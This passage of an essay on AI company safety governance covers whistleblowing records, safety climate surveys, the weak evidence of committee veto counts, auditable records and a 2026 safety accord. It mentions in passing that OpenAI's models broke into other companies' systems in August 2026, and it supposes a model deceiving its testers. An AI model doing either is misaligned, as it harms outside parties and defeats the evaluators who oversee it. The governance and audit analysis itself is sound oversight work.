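The index is most useful where it compares policies with what companies have done. Reviewers thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Reviewers disagreed about companies with no known incidents. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave credit for the absence of reported retaliation. That absence could mean nobody suffered retaliation, or that nobody dared to report anything.

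The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. The overall grades also partly reflect policy views, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A governance grade of B is therefore best read as the opinion of informed critics working mostly from public evidence.

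### What staff say

Interviews with ethics staff provide detail, but the samples are too small to compare companies. Other industries survey staff on safety climate, their shared perception of how much priority their organisation really gives to safety. The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980, after surveying workers at 20 factories.

In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "my manager would stop the job to fix a hazard even if we were behind schedule". Researchers check that colleagues give similar answers, because otherwise there is no shared perception to measure. They then average the answers for each team or site. An AI company could ask its evaluation staff whether their manager would postpone a launch to let them finish a test.

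The results of these surveys have some connection to real harm. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety. Of the many possible influences the studies covered, including workers' personalities and their attitudes to their jobs, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

But an association between safety climate and injuries could arise because accidents change people's opinions. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that management doesn't care about safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured injuries after the climate survey from those that measured injuries before it. Past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate still predicted later injuries to some extent, and the most reliable predictor was whether workers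 thought management was committed to safety. The link was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is of limited use.

A survey at OpenAI in August 2026, just after its models had broken into other companies' systems, would probably have found a poor safety climate, even though OpenAI was introducing much stricter controls at the time. A company that surveys its staff only after incidents will therefore learn mostly about the incidents. If it surveyed them on a fixed schedule, it could see whether the climate had worsened before an incident.

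Results about injuries also may not apply to disasters. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Workers can be careful about ladders and gloves at a plant where nobody maintains the pressure valves. Similarly, staff at an AI company might accurately report that managers take offensive outputs seriously, even though the same managers ignore signs that a model is deceiving its testers.

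No frontier AI company appears to have published a safety climate survey, though a few frameworks mention related practices. According to Stelling and colleagues, NVIDIA interviews its engineers about early warning signs of risk, and xAI may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Both practices could reveal useful warnings, but neither measures whether people feel able to object to a launch. Open letters and leaks to journalists show that some staff are worried, but the people who sign or leak are not a random sample of staff.

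Companies may have internal surveys that nobody outside has seen. Boeing's 2016 survey of its certification staff became public only because a congressional committee investigated two crashes. If an AI company published such a survey, readers would need the response rate to interpret it. Suppose 60% of staff answer, and 80% of those feel safe objecting to a launch. The figure for all staff could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, because none or all of the people who did not answer might feel safe.

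### Why a count of vetoes misleads

A company's decisions are better evidence than its promises or its staff's impressions, and the obvious measure is how often an oversight body has stopped a release. But if a committee has reviewed 20 releases and halted none, that record is weaker evidence than it seems that the committee is a rubber stamp.

This example assumes that the committee is equally likely to be active or passive. A passive committee never halts a release. An active one halts 5% of releases, so the chance that it would halt none of 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If 20 releases pass without a halt, the probability that the committee is active falls, by Bayes' rule, from 50% to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1), or about 26%.

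An active committee might halt only 1% of releases if product teams expect its objections and fix most problems beforehand. The chance of no halts in 20 releases is then 82%, so observing none lowers the probability that the committee is active only to 45%.

| How often an active committee halts a release | Chance that it halts none of 20 | Probability that the committee is active after 20 releases without a halt | Releases without a halt needed to bring that probability down to 5% |
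|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 26% | 58 |
| 1% | 82% | 45% | 293 |

The better a committee is at making teams careful, the fewer releases it has to halt, and the more its record resembles that of a committee that does nothing. If an active committee would halt 1 in 100 releases, then at 20 releases a year it would take almost 15 years without a halt to be fairly sure that the committee was passive.

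A high count is ambiguous too. A committee that halts one release in four may be vigilant or too cautious, or the product teams may be sending it unfinished work. If outsiders judged committees by this number, a company could raise it by having the committee hold back a minor feature that was going to be late anyway.

Outsiders do not even have this number for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

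He would presumably have refused to answer whether or not the committee had acted, so his refusal is not evidence that it has done nothing. If he had said that it had never halted a release, the calculation above suggests that outsiders would have learned fairly little. His refusal to discuss mitigations is a greater loss, because they are probably much more common than halts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy non-profit that has criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's commitments might be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which.

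### Records that would tell more

Suppose an active committee attaches a condition that the product team had not planned, such as a stronger filter, to 30% of releases. A passive committee attaches one to 5%, perhaps because a member occasionally has a good idea. If none of 20 releases has such a condition, the probability that the committee is active falls from 50% to about 0.2%. If six of the 20 have one, it rises to about 99.8%. Conditions are much more informative than halts here because an active committee imposes them often.

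The result holds only if the conditions require changes the team had not already planned. A passive committee could "require" a filter that the team had already built. If it did this for 30% of releases too, and outsiders could not tell the difference, finding six conditions in 20 releases would leave the probability at 50%. The product team should therefore file its intended launch date, users and safeguards before the review starts, so that anyone with access to the records can compare the plan with what the company released.

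Alongside conditions, a company could usefully log the concerns that staff raise, the time it takes to answer each one, and every case in which an executive overrules an oversight body, with the reasons. All four records can be gamed.

| Record | What it could reveal | How a company could game it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | Whether people use the reporting channels | Steer staff towards informal chats that nobody logs | Ask randomly chosen staff what they have raised, then look for it in the log |
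| Time to answer | Whether answers arrive while they can still affect the launch | Send quick replies with no content | Read a sample of replies and ask the recipients whether these addressed the concern |
| Conditions imposed | Whether review changes releases | Require what the team already planned | Compare the plan filed before the review with the released product |
| Overrulings, with reasons | Who prevails in a disagreement | Persuade reviewers to withdraw objections, so that there is nothing to overrule | Compare early drafts of recommendations with final ones |

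The number of concerns raised is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because more reports may mean more danger or more willingness to speak, as with reports of drug errors in hospitals. The number is more informative alongside the responses to those concerns. If staff raise 40 concerns in a year and all get a polite reply but none leads to a test, a condition or a delay, the channel probably has little effect.

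The Challenger launch shows what these records could miss. The engineers at Thiokol, NASA's contractor, got an answer to their objection within hours, and NASA never formally overruled the company because Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection themselves. A log of concerns, response times and overrulings would have suggested that oversight was working. A company should therefore also record withdrawn objections, who withdrew them, and any new evidence for doing so.

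If nobody raises a concern, the logs also contain nothing to examine. A company can still test its oversight by planting a concern. In the hypothetical launch, an auditor could have the evaluation lead send a realistic but invented warning up through the four managers, then check whether it reached the executive, how long it took and whether it still included the 10% estimate. Airport security agencies run similar tests. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that a count of confiscated weapons would not have revealed.

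Planted warnings may lead staff to treat real warnings as drills, and managers may resent the deception. The company should therefore announce that it runs such tests (though not when), use them rarely, and reveal each one before it delays a real launch.

None of these methods fully shows what would have happened without the oversight body. For minor, low-risk product changes, a company could find out by sending a random half to human reviewers, approving the rest automatically, and comparing the faults that users later report. The comparison would also reflect any serious problems that the reviewers catch before release. This method would not work for frontier models. A company releases too few of them for a meaningful comparison, and skipping the review of a potentially dangerous model for an experiment would be reckless.

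### Who could check the records

A company that keeps its own log can leave things out of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine how AI companies make safety decisions as well as how their models behave. They want auditors to have access to confidential material, including governance records and interviews with staff, and to choose their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's.

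Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them, so they might accept an incomplete log. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues equate the first level with the best current practice. They recommend the second, which involves more confidential access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

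An auditor can check whether a log of concerns is complete without the most advanced methods, by interviewing randomly chosen employees and looking in the log for the concerns they say they raised. Suppose 20% of the concerns that staff raise never enter the log, and the interviewed employees describe 15 concerns. If each has an independent 20% chance of being missing, the chance that all 15 are in the log is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so the auditor would almost certainly notice a gap. This works only if employees trust the auditor enough to be candid and managers cannot choose who gets interviewed.

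The auditor also needs a reason to report the gap. A company that selects and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too critical, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this arrangement affects what auditors report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

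Confidentiality makes it hard to publish individual cases, since a company may not want rivals to know about an unreleased model. But Kolter's reason for not answering would not prevent an auditor from publishing totals. An auditor could report that a committee imposed new conditions on six of 20 releases, and that executives overruled it once, without revealing any product plans. The company's board could receive the full report.

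In September 2026, the White House announced an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

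The accord is still voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow check of its paperwork, so the terms of these contracts will matter more than the hiring. Auditors could find out whether reviews change releases if they are allowed to read the safety committee's minutes and interview staff in private. If they see only the published framework, they could not add much to what Stelling and colleagues did.

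*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three recent congressional bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. The third, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. These evaluators would have their own evidence about a model, so they could notice if a company's reviewers had approved something the reviewers should have questioned. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
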